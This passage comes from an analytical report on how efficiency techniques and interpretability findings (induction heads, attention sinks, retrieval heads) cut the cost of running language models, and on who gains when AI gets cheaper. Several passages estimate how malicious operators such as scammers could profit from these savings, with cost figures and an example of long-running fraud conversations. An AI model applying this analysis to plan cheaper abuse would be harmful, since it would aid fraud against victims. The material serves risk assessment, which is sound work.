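Confidence might be the probability of the top-ranked token, and λ is a threshold the operator chooses. A higher threshold is safer but saves less computation. CALM (2022) added such a rule to existing models. *N-vium* (2026) lists CALM's drawbacks: it has to approximate the keys and values missing from the skipped layers, it doesn't sample exactly from the full model's probabilities, and it lowers output quality.

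Checking confidence also takes compute. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, turning a vector into probabilities takes about a billion operations and a layer takes 436 million, so a full check after every layer would use more than twice as much compute as the layers. With a single check halfway through the layers, about one token in eight would have to stop there to offset the compute used by the check. Designers can reduce this compute by using a small classifier to estimate confidence, but the classifier adds its own errors.

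The missing keys and values are a bigger obstacle. *River-LLM* (2026) reports that a one-billion-parameter Llama model could run up to 3.3 times as fast on GSM8K, with a 6 per cent drop in accuracy, if finding the missing entries and deciding when to exit took no time. But the software must either compute the entries later, which loses much of the saving, or use substitutes, which lowers quality. *River-LLM* concludes that practical systems often don't achieve the expected speed-up.

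*N-vium* avoids the approximation by postponing the upper layers' work and doing it for several tokens together. The chip still does that arithmetic, but it reads the upper layers' parameters once for the group instead of once per token. This helps when the chip spends most of its time reading memory, but the design requires training a model from scratch.

*RKSC* (2026) combines confidence-based early exit with the reuse of stored keys and values in multi-step problems. On a single A100, it made models with 7 billion parameters 2.6 to 3.2 times as fast on average and a 10-billion-parameter model 3.6 times as fast. Most of the speedup came from the reuse rather than from early exit. The tests used only 50 problems per dataset, so the measured rate at which early exit skipped work is uncertain by 10 to 18 percentage points.

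### Training models to allocate unevenly

A model that learns to use computation unevenly should lose less performance than one that engineers trim after training. Mixture-of-Depths, a 2024 design, lets a transformer select which layers to use for each token. When a token skips a layer, its vector stays unchanged.

*Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers* tests a related idea on models that repeat a block of layers. Besides the artificial tasks, it includes an experiment with a Llama-based model that normally makes eight passes through the block. The researchers trained it on about 5 billion tokens of mathematical text with two controllers, one that sets the number of passes for each token in advance and one that determines after each pass whether to stop. They tested it on school maths problems, some made harder by adding one or two clauses. The table gives accuracy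 in per cent, with the average number of passes in brackets.

| Problems | Always eight passes | Depth fixed in advance | Stopping decided along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.3 (8) | 45.7 (6.1) | 43.7 (4.1) |
| One added clause | 23.5 (8) | 24.1 (6.0) | 23.0 (4.1) |
| Two added clauses | 5.8 (8) | 5.8 (6.0) | 5.1 (4.0) |

The second controller halves the work in the repeated block and its share of the key-value cache, with a loss of at most 2.6 points. But neither controller used more passes on the harder problems. These models might have done about as well with a fixed four or six passes, and a comparison with eight passes cannot rule this out. This design also makes missing keys and values easier to handle. When a token stops early, later tokens use its last stored entry, which comes from the same layers with the same parameters.

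Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptMoE*, reduce the number of tokens instead. Their model, built at ByteDance, has a few ordinary layers at each end and a large mixture-of-experts stack in the middle. Before the middle stack, a small module compares each token with the one before it and computes

boundary score = ½ · (1 − cosine similarity)

using learned projections of the two vectors. A score of 0.5 or more starts a new group. Tokens in the same group enter the middle stack as one vector, so an average group size of two halves the number of vectors the expensive layers have to process.

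To test whether this was better than treating tokens equally, Huang and colleagues used the saved operations to widen the middle stack, keeping the total number of parameters the same. Their 12-billion-parameter model scored 36.4 on a collection of benchmarks, against 35.6 for the ordinary design. When they merged every two tokens regardless of content, the score fell to 34.2. The gain therefore depended on choosing which tokens to merge, although the differences are small and come from one set of tests.

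The speed tests used a model with 300 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active. The configurations meant for efficiency generated text 32 to 117 per cent faster than the ordinary design and processed prompts 25 to 175 per cent faster, with the largest gains on long texts. The generation tests used batches of 256 requests, a workload that fits a provider rather than someone with one chip. The quality tests used models of up to 90 billion parameters, so the speed and quality figures come from different models.

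An operator could in principle convert an existing model. Huang and colleagues converted a 90-billion-parameter model at an average group size of 1.5, and it performed at least as well as an ordinary model given the same further training. Repeating some of the middle layers raised the overall score by 5.5 points. But the conversion took about 440 billion tokens of training, more than a thousand times what Gromov and colleagues used for healing. For a model with 2.5 billion active parameters, that is about 6.6 × 10²¹ operations, at the usual six per active parameter per training token. This would take about 4,300 hours on one H100, or roughly a week on 25, at the rate Meta reached when it trained Llama 3. The real figure would be higher because the estimate excludes the comparisons between tokens and the inefficiency of training a mixture of experts.

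A state or a rich criminal group could afford that cost, though the criminal group would also need the data and the engineers. Few malicious actors could afford to train a competitive model from scratch, which costs far more. Most would wait for a developer to release a model that already has the improvement.

### Skipping work inside attention

Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *MassAlloc Attention*, apply the idea to attention over long texts. In such texts, most earlier tokens end up with almost no weight. MassAlloc still compares the current token with all of them, but it skips the subsequent work for blocks of tokens that matter too little. It skips a block when, for every query it is processing together,

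exp(largest score in the block) / Z < τ / L

where Z is the sum of the exponentials of the scores it has kept so far, L is the number of tokens the query can see, and τ is a tolerance. Shi and colleagues set τ to 1. This means that a block is skipped only if each of its tokens would get less than an equal share of the attention, which at 32,000 tokens is about 0.003 per cent.

For a 14-billion-parameter model, this cut the total operations in training by 2.5 per cent with texts of 4,000 tokens and by 23.1 per cent with texts of 32,000. The saving was smaller with the shorter texts because attention over earlier tokens takes up little of their computation. The model performed about as well as an otherwise identical one with ordinary attention, scoring 72.5 on knowledge tests and 64.7 on reasoning, compared with 72.3 and 64.5.

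In timing tests at 128,000 tokens on eight H100s, attention ran 2.2 times as fast in the forward pass of training, 3.0 times as fast in the backward pass, and 1.6 times as fast when generating text. These figures cover attention alone. If attention took half of the time per generated token, the whole model would generate text about 1.2 times as fast. Peak memory stayed the same, and the key-value cache doesn't shrink.

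In one comparison, Shi and colleagues gave several methods the same total amount of work and measured how much attention weight each one missed. A fixed plan that assigned work by layer, head and position missed 0.17 per cent on average, while MassAlloc, which allocates work separately for each input, missed 0.019 per cent. Even an accurate map of the important heads would therefore be a worse guide than scores the model computes anyway.

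Shi and colleagues trained their 14-billion-parameter models with the method from the start and adapted a 32-billion-parameter model through further training, using 128 H100s in both cases. The method's errors are small enough that someone might be able to use it in a model trained with ordinary attention without further training, but they measured those errors on a model that had been trained with the method. They have released the code.

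Some designs change the shape of the computation without reducing it. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) trained small models that pass their final internal state on to the next step, so that work on one token can continue on the next. On a puzzle game and on about a billion tokens of web text, these models did best with two to four wide layers, while comparable models without the carried state benefited from more layers. A shallow model could answer faster if the hardware can run the wide layers in parallel. Anokhin and colleagues describe this speedup as a potential gain, and a model has to be trained from scratch to use the design.

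### Lower precision and smaller models

An operator who knows nothing about layers or heads can still store the parameters with fewer bits. Standard software does this automatically, and other people have often already done it for popular open-weight models. Men and colleagues downloaded a 4-bit Llama 2 7B for their speed test. They also used MMLU to compare storing parameters with fewer bits against pruning, which removed 27 per cent of the parameters. The memory figures below follow from 7 billion parameters at 16 or 4 bits each.

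| Version of Llama 2 7B | Memory for parameters (gigabytes) | MMLU score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits | 14 | 45.4 |
| 4 bits | 3.5 | 44.9 |
| Layers removed, 16 bits | 10 | 44.0 |
| 4 bits, then layers removed | 2.6 | 42.4 |
| Layers removed, then 4 bits | 2.6 | 41.2 |

Lowering precision to 4 bits cuts memory use by 75 per cent and the MMLU score by half a point, while pruning cuts memory use by 27 per cent and the score by 1.4 points. For a single user, speed depends mostly on how quickly the chip can read parameters from memory, so reading a quarter of the bytes could in principle make the model up to four times as fast, compared with 1.4 times for pruning. The choice of test also favours pruning, because pruned models do well on tests like MMLU. Removing layers from a model already at 4 bits saves less than another gigabyte and lowers the score by at least 2.5 points.

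Choosing a smaller model is as simple as pruning a larger one. Men and colleagues pruned Llama 2 13B to about 9.8 billion parameters and also tested the intact 7-billion-parameter model, which allows a rough comparison. Averaged over 13 benchmarks, the pruned model scored 50.5, the intact 7-billion-parameter model 47.8, and the intact 13-billion-parameter model 55.1. A straight line between the two intact models gives a score of about 51 at 9.8 billion parameters, so the pruned model performed roughly as expected for its size. It scored clearly higher than the 7-billion-parameter model on MMLU, but lower on HellaSwag (66.6 against 71.3) and on writing summaries (17.6 against 19.4).

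For maths, switching to a smaller model looks much better than removing layers. Shrestha and colleagues removed some of a Llama model's layers and retrained it on GSM8K, but it still scored 28 points below the original. When Du and colleagues switched from a 72-billion-parameter model to a 7-billion-parameter one, scores fell by only 5 to 7 points. The tests and models differ, so one shouldn't read much into the exact gap. But an operator who needs correct answers and can choose from a family of models would do well to try the smaller ones before removing layers.

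Long texts are the main exception. Storing parameters in fewer bits doesn't reduce the number of comparisons between tokens, and a smaller model still has to compare each new token with every earlier one. Someone running agents that work through very long histories could therefore gain from adding a method like MassAlloc or ConceptMoE to these simpler ones.

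## The historical record: when findings about internals led to cheaper designs

H3, StreamingLLM and DuoAttention reduce the resources needed to process long texts, and all three designs draw on observations of what attention heads do. They help show how often knowledge of a model's internals has made models more efficient. A citation is weak evidence that a finding contributed to a design, because designers may cite a finding that their work depended on, one that merely suggested an idea, or one that only seemed related.

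### Induction heads

An induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If a text reads "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the head raises the probability that "sat" comes next. Researchers at Anthropic first described these heads in very small models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) then examined whether they also explain much of what large models do.

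The mechanism requires two heads in different layers. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the vector of the next token, so the vector for "sat" also records that "cat" came before it. When the model reaches the second "cat", the induction head attends to "sat", because its vector records a preceding "cat", and copies it towards the output. This works for any pair of tokens, even in random sequences, which is how Olsson and colleagues detect induction heads. A single-layer model cannot form an induction head because the second head needs the first head's output.

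They connected these heads to in-context learning, a model's ability to predict later tokens better as it reads more of a text. They measured it as

in-context learning = loss at token 50 − loss at token 500

where the loss is higher the worse the model predicts a token. In the models they trained, this quantity rose abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and induction heads formed in the same period. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, in-context learning shifted with them. The full analysis covered 34 models and more than 50,000 tests in which the researchers switched off an attention head. They consider the evidence that induction heads produce most in-context learning strong for small models made only of attention layers, but mainly correlational for large ones.

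Olsson and colleagues were motivated by safety. They hoped reverse-engineering models would help anticipate problems in more powerful ones, and they studied in-context learning partly because it makes a model's behaviour after a long text harder to predict.

### From induction heads to H3

In December of the same year, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used the induction head as a test for a rival to attention called the state-space model. Such a model keeps a running state of fixed size and updates it with every token:

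new state = A · old state + B · input

output = C · new state + D · input

where A, B, C and D are matrices learned in training. Generating a token takes the same amount of work however long the text is, and no cache builds up. The drawback is that everything the model will need later has to fit into the state, and state-space models predicted language less well than transformers of the same size.

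To find out why, Fu and colleagues trained two-layer models on two artificial tasks. In the induction task, a special marker appears in a sequence and again at the end, and the model has to produce the token that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the sequence consists of pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3", and the model has to give the number paired with a given letter. Guessing scores 5 per cent on the induction task and 25 per cent on recall. S4D and Gated State Spaces in the table are earlier state-space designs. The perplexities are for 12-layer models trained on 50 billion tokens of web text. Lower perplexity is better.

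| Design | Induction task (%) | Associative recall (%) | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 | not reported |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 | – |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the earlier designs lacked two abilities, remembering what came after a particular token and comparing tokens across the text. They built the H3 layer to supply both:

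output = Q × long memory(short memory(K) × V)

Q, K and V are three projections of the input, loosely like the queries, keys and values of attention, and × multiplies vectors entry by entry. Both memories are state-space models. The short one holds the last few tokens, and the long one can hold information for the rest of the text. If the pair "a 3" appears, the short memory still contains "a" when "3" arrives, so the inner multiplication passes "3" into the long memory. When "a" appears again, multiplying by Q retrieves "3". This resembles the pair of heads that Olsson and colleagues described, where one records what came just before and the other uses that record later.

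The work on induction heads clearly influenced this design. Fu and colleagues cite the argument that tasks of this kind account for most in-context learning, which gave them a reason to think that passing the tests would improve ordinary language modelling. But associative recall comes from a 2016 paper by Ba and colleagues, and the arrangement of Q, K and V comes from linear attention, an approximation of attention that needs less computation. Fu and colleagues name linear attention as an inspiration too. Someone who knew only those two older ideas could plausibly have designed something similar, though perhaps later.

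The tests were also an imperfect guide. Gated State Spaces did worse than S4D on both artificial tasks, yet predicted web text better. H3's perplexity was 3 points lower than that of Gated State Spaces when neither model had attention layers, but only 0.2 lower when both kept two ordinary ones. A designer who had never heard of induction heads could have obtained most of the benefit by keeping two attention layers in the model.

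H3 made generation faster. On an 80-gigabyte A100 with batches of 64 requests, a hybrid H3 model with 1.3 billion parameters generated 1,980 tokens per second after prompts of 512 tokens, compared with 1,340 for a transformer of the same size. After prompts of 1,536 tokens, the hybrid generated 1,240 tokens per second and the transformer 520, making the hybrid 2.4 times as fast. This speed comes from the fixed-size state, which earlier state-space models already had. The induction-head tests helped raise the quality of this already efficient kind of model enough for it to compete with transformers.

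Fu and colleagues wanted to improve both language modelling and hardware use, and part of their paper is unrelated to induction heads. That part describes their software, FlashConv, which speeds up the training of state-space models by breaking a long calculation into blocks that suit the chip. Its ideas came from classical signal processing and earlier work on fast attention.

*Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of state-space models, credits H3 with being the first to close most of the gap with attention in language modelling. It also describes FlashConv as a direct ancestor of the software used by later models in the family. FlashConv owes nothing to interpretability, so at least some of H3's influence did not come from findings about internals. The survey also notes that H3 and its relatives have a remaining weakness because they update the state by the same rule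 whatever the token. Later designs, the best known being Mamba, let the rule depend on the token. H3 therefore matters mainly as a step towards other models. The largest version had 2.7 billion parameters, and nobody can turn an existing transformer into an H3 model by changing a setting, so a harmful operator would have had to train one or wait for a developer to release something better.

### The alarm over H3

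*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a post on an AI safety forum, presented H3 as a real example of a worry that had until then been mostly theoretical. It also pointed to Hyena, a later design that builds on H3. The Hyena paper's acknowledgements state that the work would not have been possible without research on the mechanisms of transformers, and they cite Olsson and colleagues among others. Taken literally, this claims a stronger dependence on such research than anything in the H3 paper's account of its design. But acknowledgements tend to be generous with credit, and these don't identify which part of Hyena required which finding.

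The post said the two papers "will probably not shorten AI timelines much" because this type of architecture seemed unlikely to become the state of the art. But it raised the concern that if understanding a model's mechanisms had helped someone design a competitor once, it could happen again with larger consequences.

One commenter pointed out in a reply that researchers had credited interpretability for improvements before, but knew of none that had lasted as models grew. The commenter warned against taking much comfort from this, because very few ideas for improving neural networks last, whatever their origin. Each failure is therefore weak evidence, while a single success could have a large effect. For example, if every design inspired by interpretability had a 2 per cent chance of becoming standard, there would be about an 82 per cent chance that ten such designs all failed. Ten failures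 would therefore be only weak evidence that the chance was zero rather than 2 per cent.

In other replies, one commenter thought that papers using interpretability to improve models were better and more numerous than papers using it to make them safer. Another replied that anyone pessimistic about what the field has done for safety should be equally pessimistic about what it can do for capabilities. That seems right, but the argument is only about consistency and doesn't show how large either effect is.

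The forum discussion was about how soon very capable AI will arrive, not about whether harmful systems become cheaper. A method that halves the cost of running a mediocre model might not bring forward the most advanced systems but still help someone who sends scam messages. Considering the cost of harmful systems does not make H3 more worrying, for the reasons about training and availability given above, but it could make a method that works on already downloaded models more worrying.

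### Attention sinks and StreamingLLM

*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) introduced one such method, StreamingLLM, to keep a chat assistant running through conversations much longer than the texts it was trained on. The obvious approach, window attention, keeps memory use constant by storing keys and values only for the most recent tokens. But some models fail as soon as the first token drops out of the cache, even when it is thousands of tokens away and has no bearing on the current sentence.

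Xiao and colleagues looked at where the attention was going. In Llama 2 7B, beyond the bottom two layers, heads throughout the model put a great deal of weight on the first token of the text. They call such tokens attention sinks. The explanation begins with the formula that turns a head's scores into weights:

weight of token i = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

A head's attention weights must add up to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. The first tokens are well placed to receive it because every later token can attend to them.

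Removing a sink is so damaging because its weight moves to the other tokens. Suppose the first token is the sink and has a score of 10, while a thousand recent tokens have scores of 0. The sink contributes about 22,000 to the softmax sum and the other tokens contribute 1,000 in total, so the sink takes roughly 96 per cent of the weight. If the software drops it, each recent token gets 23 times as much weight as before, and a head that added almost nothing to the residual stream now adds a large, meaningless mixture.

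To test whether the content of the first tokens mattered, Xiao and colleagues replaced the first four with line breaks. Llama 2 13B had a perplexity of 5,158 on a long book when the cache held only the 1,024 most recent tokens. Perplexity was 5.40 when the cache held the original first four tokens and 1,020 recent ones, and 5.60 when line breaks replaced those four. The position of the first tokens therefore matters much more than their meaning. The next table shows how many first tokens each model needs for a fixed total cache size.

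| Model | No first tokens | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3,360 | 11.9 | 10.5 | 9.6 | 9.5 |
| MPT-7B | 460 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.6 | 12.0 | 12.1 | 12.1 | 12.0 |
| Falcon-7B | 17.9 | 12.1 | 12.1 | 12.1 | 12.1 |

Pythia and Falcon get worse without a sink but don't collapse. A designer who had tested only those two might have seen a modest loss of quality and never looked for the cause.

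StreamingLLM keeps the first four tokens and a sliding window of recent ones, and renumbers them by their place in the cache. If the cache holds tokens 0 to 3 and 6 to 8, StreamingLLM numbers them 0 to 6 and the next token 7. The position numbers therefore never exceed those used in training. With this method, models from the Llama 2, MPT, Falcon and Pythia families processed texts of up to 4 million tokens without further training.

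Limiting the cache can save a lot of memory. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, a full cache for 4 million tokens would take 524 gigabytes and need seven 80-gigabyte chips for the cache alone, while a cache of 4,096 entries takes about half a gigabyte. Xiao and colleagues also report generation up to 22.2 times as fast as with a method that recomputes the whole window for every new token, which they describe as the only viable alternative for streaming. Someone processing a text that fits within the model's normal limit should not expect a speedup close to that.

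The method also has a serious limitation because the model loses access to everything outside the window. If a fraudster used it to talk with one victim for weeks, the program would never run out of memory, but it would lose the victim's name unless the name came up again. The fraudster could get a similar result without knowing about attention sinks, by restarting the model every few thousand tokens with a short summary. StreamingLLM helps most when work is continuous and old material doesn't matter.

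In this case the finding did lead to the method, within a single paper. Xiao and colleagues, who worked at MIT, Meta, Carnegie Mellon and Nvidia, examined the model to find the cause of an engineering problem and based their fix on what they found. Their aim was efficient deployment, so this was not safety research that someone else later put to another use.

This one paper's contribution is less clear. Xiao and colleagues note that researchers working on low-precision storage had made similar observations, and that Miller had already proposed in 2023 adding 1 to the denominator of the weight formula, so that a head can give every token a weight near zero. An engineer might also have found the remedy by luck, since keeping a few tokens from the start is easy to try. The explanation makes it much easier to see why the trick works and when it should carry over to another model, but an operator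 can use the published code without knowing the explanation or having the skill to find it.

The analysis also suggested a change to training. Xiao and colleagues trained three small, 160-million-parameter models: an ordinary one, one with Miller's formula, and one with a learned token at the start of every training text. The ordinary model had a perplexity of 18.5 with one initial token in the cache and needed more initial tokens to reach about 18.0. The model with the learned token needed only that token to reach 18.0. If a developer trained a model this way, everyone who downloaded it would benefit, as with the smaller cache in Llama 3. The benefit is slight, though, because a model without the learned token only has to store three more tokens.

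Attention sinks also help explain why removing "garbage" heads, which attend mostly to the marker at the start of a text, did so little harm. A head that puts nearly all its attention on a sink probably contributes little, so an operator may be able to remove the head. But the remaining heads may still depend on the sink, so the operator may not be able to remove the sink itself.

### Retrieval heads and DuoAttention

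Some heads need more than a short window. An induction head that has to find an earlier "cat" will fail if the software has discarded that part of the text. Heads that fetch particular information from far back are called retrieval heads. *DuoAttention* (2024) separates them from streaming heads, which can work with only the first few tokens and the recent ones, and uses the distinction to process long texts with less memory and computation.

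Retrieval heads keep keys and values for the whole text, so the model can still use information from outside the window, while streaming heads keep only a short cache like StreamingLLM's. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, a text of 100,000 tokens normally takes about 13.1 gigabytes of cache. If half of the sets of keys and values could be cut to 1,000 tokens each, the total would fall to about 6.6 gigabytes. The saving approaches one half as the text gets longer but can't exceed it, because the other half of the cache keeps growing.

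In Llama 3, four query heads share each set of keys and values, so the software can shorten a set only if none of the four needs distant tokens. If half of all heads were retrieval heads and they were scattered at random, only one set in 16 could be shortened, on average. Similar heads might well cluster together in practice, but the example shows why knowing which heads are retrieval heads can save less memory in a model whose cache is already smaller.

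Of the three designs, this one depends most directly on knowing what the model's parts do, because it treats retrieval and streaming heads differently and needs some way to tell them apart. H3's tests could have come from elsewhere, and someone could have found StreamingLLM's four tokens by chance. This design's purpose is again efficiency, a goal given in the paper's subtitle.

MassAlloc chooses which parts of the text to skip for each input, and it missed far less attention weight than a fixed plan that used the same amount of computation. However, a fixed split of heads can save memory that MassAlloc does not, because the software knows in advance which keys and values it can discard. A fixed map could therefore still be useful to an operator who is short of memory, though one who is short of computing time might do better without it.

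### The dispute over interpretability's track record

Commenters on *request stop advancing ai capabilities*, a 2023 forum post, discussed whether cases like these together pose a real problem. One argued that nobody can cleanly separate advancing capabilities from safety research, because a good interpretability tool is also a debugging tool, and engineers in fields such as computer graphics progress much faster when they can see what their software is doing.

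Another user challenged them to name one substantial advance in the state of the art that transparency research (the study of what goes on inside models) had decisively influenced. He wrote that the record showed "pretty much zero capabilities externalities". *All of Dan H's Comments + Replies* identifies him as Dan H, and another user there refers to the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, as his team. The person who replied to him offered Hyena as the most likely counterexample but cautioned that it would count only if it made longer texts possible, as promised.

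H3 doesn't meet Dan H's challenge as he set it. The induction-head work did influence H3, but not decisively, and two attention layers could replace most of what that work added. Hyena's acknowledgement is stronger evidence of influence, but it doesn't show a substantial advance. On these two cases Dan H's argument is stronger, at least if "pretty much zero" means that the effects were small rather than absent.

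StreamingLLM is a harder case for him. Examining attention weights decisively influenced its design, and it went further than earlier methods on a practical problem. It is also a good example of the debugging the first commenter had in mind, since Xiao and colleagues plotted where the attention went to find out why a more efficient method had failed. He could answer that the work came from efficiency engineers, so it isn't an unintended effect of safety research, and that it only made models more efficient on very long inputs, not more capable.

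The second answer would exclude most of what matters for harmful systems, because a criminal with a fixed budget benefits from a lower price whether or not the model has gained new abilities. For misuse, capability externalities have to include cost reductions. In another comment, Dan H wrote that he doesn't equate general capabilities with making a system more valuable. That distinction is reasonable for someone worried about how powerful the most advanced models will become.

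He also proposed settling such disputes by measuring whether a method improves a model's performance on a safety goal without improving its general abilities. This works well for a finished technique that changes a model, such as a way of detecting hidden malicious behaviour, but it would have missed both of the clearest cases here. The induction-head paper described a mechanism rather than an improved model, so there was nothing to score, and its influence came months later through other people's work. StreamingLLM would have shown little or no gain on an ordinary accuracy test, because such tests rarely run to millions of tokens and don't measure memory use. To assess misuse, researchers would have to measure the compute and memory needed to reach a given score, and repeat the test as others built on the finding.

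The first answer, about who did the work, is stronger. Of these three designs, only H3 takes its main interpretability finding from researchers who were explicitly pursuing safety, and that finding was one of several inspirations. StreamingLLM and DuoAttention came from people who studied attention heads to make models cheaper to run. Those engineers would have had the models, the tools and a commercial reason to look even if safety researchers had published nothing. So it is fair to say that safety-motivated work has had a small effect on running costs so far, but wrong to say the same of research on model internals in general.

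Three designs are a small sample, and they are easy to find partly because their authors wrote about what inspired them. A company that used a published finding to cut costs wouldn't have to say so, and outsiders would see only a lower price. Authors may also credit a well-known finding that made little difference to what they built, which makes the finding seem more influential than it was. The published record can show that some findings about internals lead to savings, but it can't reliably show how often.

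## Economic models: who gains when AI becomes cheaper to run

When a finding about model internals makes AI cheaper to run, its effect on misuse depends on how much each kind of user could already afford. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) presents a simple model of this effect, based on earlier work by Tucker and colleagues on training with less data. The model covers training costs, so it needs some changes to apply to someone who downloads a trained model and runs it.

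### The access effect and the performance effect

The model turns money into performance in two steps:

b = h(i)

p = a(b) = a(h(i))

Here i is the money an actor spends on computing, b is the number of operations it buys, and p is the performance of the trained model, such as its accuracy on a test. The function h stands for the price performance of hardware, and a for the efficiency of the algorithms. Both improve over time, so the same spending buys better performance each year.

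This improvement has two effects. A given level of performance costs less, so more actors can afford it (the access effect), and a fixed budget buys better performance (the performance effect). Pilz and colleagues give the example of training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test, which cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

They leave the shape of the curve open. To see both effects in numbers, suppose that performance rises by one point with every tenfold increase in effective computation:

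p = log₁₀(E × i)

where E is efficiency relative to today. Three actors with fixed budgets would then reach these levels:

| Efficiency | Laboratory ($100 million) | Company ($1 million) | Individual ($10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 times | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| 1,000 times | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| 100,000 times | 13 | 11 | 9 |

If a dangerous capability appears at level 9 and efficiency triples every year, the laboratory reaches it first and the individual last, about 8.4 years later. By then the laboratory is at level 13, still four points ahead, but everyone in the table has the capability.

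In practice, large investors have often increased their lead because they also spend more each year. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates of $4.6 million for training GPT-3 in 2020 and up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. The largest developers also keep many of their algorithmic advances to themselves, but small actors can use published findings too.

The lead shrinks when performance reaches a ceiling. Software has recognised handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget would barely improve it. If performance above level 10 in the table had no extra use, the individual would catch up with the laboratory after one more tenfold gain. Some kinds of misuse may also have a low ceiling. Once a model can write a convincing scam message, a much better model may not make the scam much more profitable.

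### When defence by stronger models fails

The laboratory's lead gives it time to prepare. For example, it could use its stronger model to find and fix software vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues think this could work in some areas, but they describe several ways it could fail.

Attack may be much easier than defence, so having the better model may not help. Even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. The laboratory's performance lead over the attacker may also be too small, particularly when the attacker is a state with a large budget or when performance is close to its ceiling. Near the ceiling, the laboratory can still run many more copies of its model than the attacker can, but this helps only if more copies improve the defence.

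Even when a defence is technically possible, a laboratory may have no reason to build it unless a government pays. The defence may also require powers that people are reluctant to grant. Protecting people from manipulation by AI, for instance, could mean monitoring their private messages.

The warning time can also disappear. A developer that doesn't test its model thoroughly may learn of a dangerous capability only after releasing it. Some dangerous capabilities may also first appear in small specialised models, where large investors have no head start. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about a thousandth as much computation to train as GPT-3.

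A cheaper way of running models lowers costs for defenders as well as attackers. If both save 30 per cent, the ratio of what they can run stays the same. But they may not save equally. Layer pruning might suit a spammer but not a company that filters messages, because the filter has to keep its error rate low. Methods that need large batches or a newly trained model favour big companies, which are more often defenders.

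### What changes for inference and open-weight models

Someone who trains a model pays once, whereas someone who runs one pays for every task. A saving on inference therefore mostly increases volume:

number of tasks = budget / cost per task

On a fixed budget, cutting the cost per task by a share s multiplies the number of tasks by 1/(1 − s). A 30 per cent saving buys 43 per cent more scam messages or hours of an agent's work. The messages don't get better unless the operator spends the saving on a larger model or longer reasoning.

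Open weights change the economic model more fundamentally because only the developer has to pay for training. In the table, the individual with $10,000 starts at level 4. If the laboratory releases its level-8 model and the individual can afford to run it, they move straight to level 8. A 30 per cent saving on training would have raised them by only 0.15 points. Pilz and colleagues describe such a release as irreversible, since the developer cannot take the weights back or later impose rules on their use.

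The best performance a small operator can get therefore depends mainly on which models developers have released and which of those it can run. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It measures the lag with its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the lag at three months and 7 points.

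These estimates cover open-weight models of any size, including ones that need several data-centre chips. For a person with one good gaming card costing under $2,500, Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the lag behind the frontier was 6 to 12 months. It warned that the real lag may be somewhat longer because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks. This longer lag is probably more relevant to most small-scale misuse, although an operator can also rent larger chips.

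### How fast costs are falling

Estimates of how quickly AI gets cheaper range from less than twofold to several hundredfold a year, partly because they measure different things.

Epoch AI tracked the price per token of the cheapest model that reaches a given score. Across six benchmarks, with data up to February 2025, prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, with a median of 50. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 per year. The fastest declines began after January 2024, and using only data from then on raises the median to 200. These rates may not last, and Epoch AI left out reasoning models, which produce many more tokens per answer.

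Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the cost of running a whole test, which counts the extra tokens that reasoning models produce. They work at MIT and used prices from April 2024 to November 2025. For each benchmark they fitted

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ · performance + β₂ · time

so that β₂ gives the yearly change in price at a fixed level of performance. The main fits use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. The table shows by what factor the price fell each year, with 90 per cent confidence intervals in brackets. GPQA Diamond consists of difficult science questions, AIME of competition maths and SWE-bench Verified of real software faults to fix.

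| Benchmark | All models | Open-weight models | Open-weight, adjusted for cheaper hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 4.6 (2.2–9.6) | 3.2 (1.5–6.8) |
| AIME | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) | 4.7 (1.9–11.3) | 3.3 (1.4–7.9) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 (0.7–32.2) | too few data | too few data |

Gundlach and colleagues treat the last column as the contribution of algorithms, roughly threefold a year. Anyone can offer to run an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it, and falling profit margins should affect the trend less. The hardware adjustment is slightly uncertain, because they divide by 1.43, which corresponds to costs falling by 30 per cent a year, while the title of the analysis they cite refers to performance per dollar rising by about 30 per cent. Dividing by 1.3 instead would give about 3.5 for GPQA Diamond, well within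 the margin of error.

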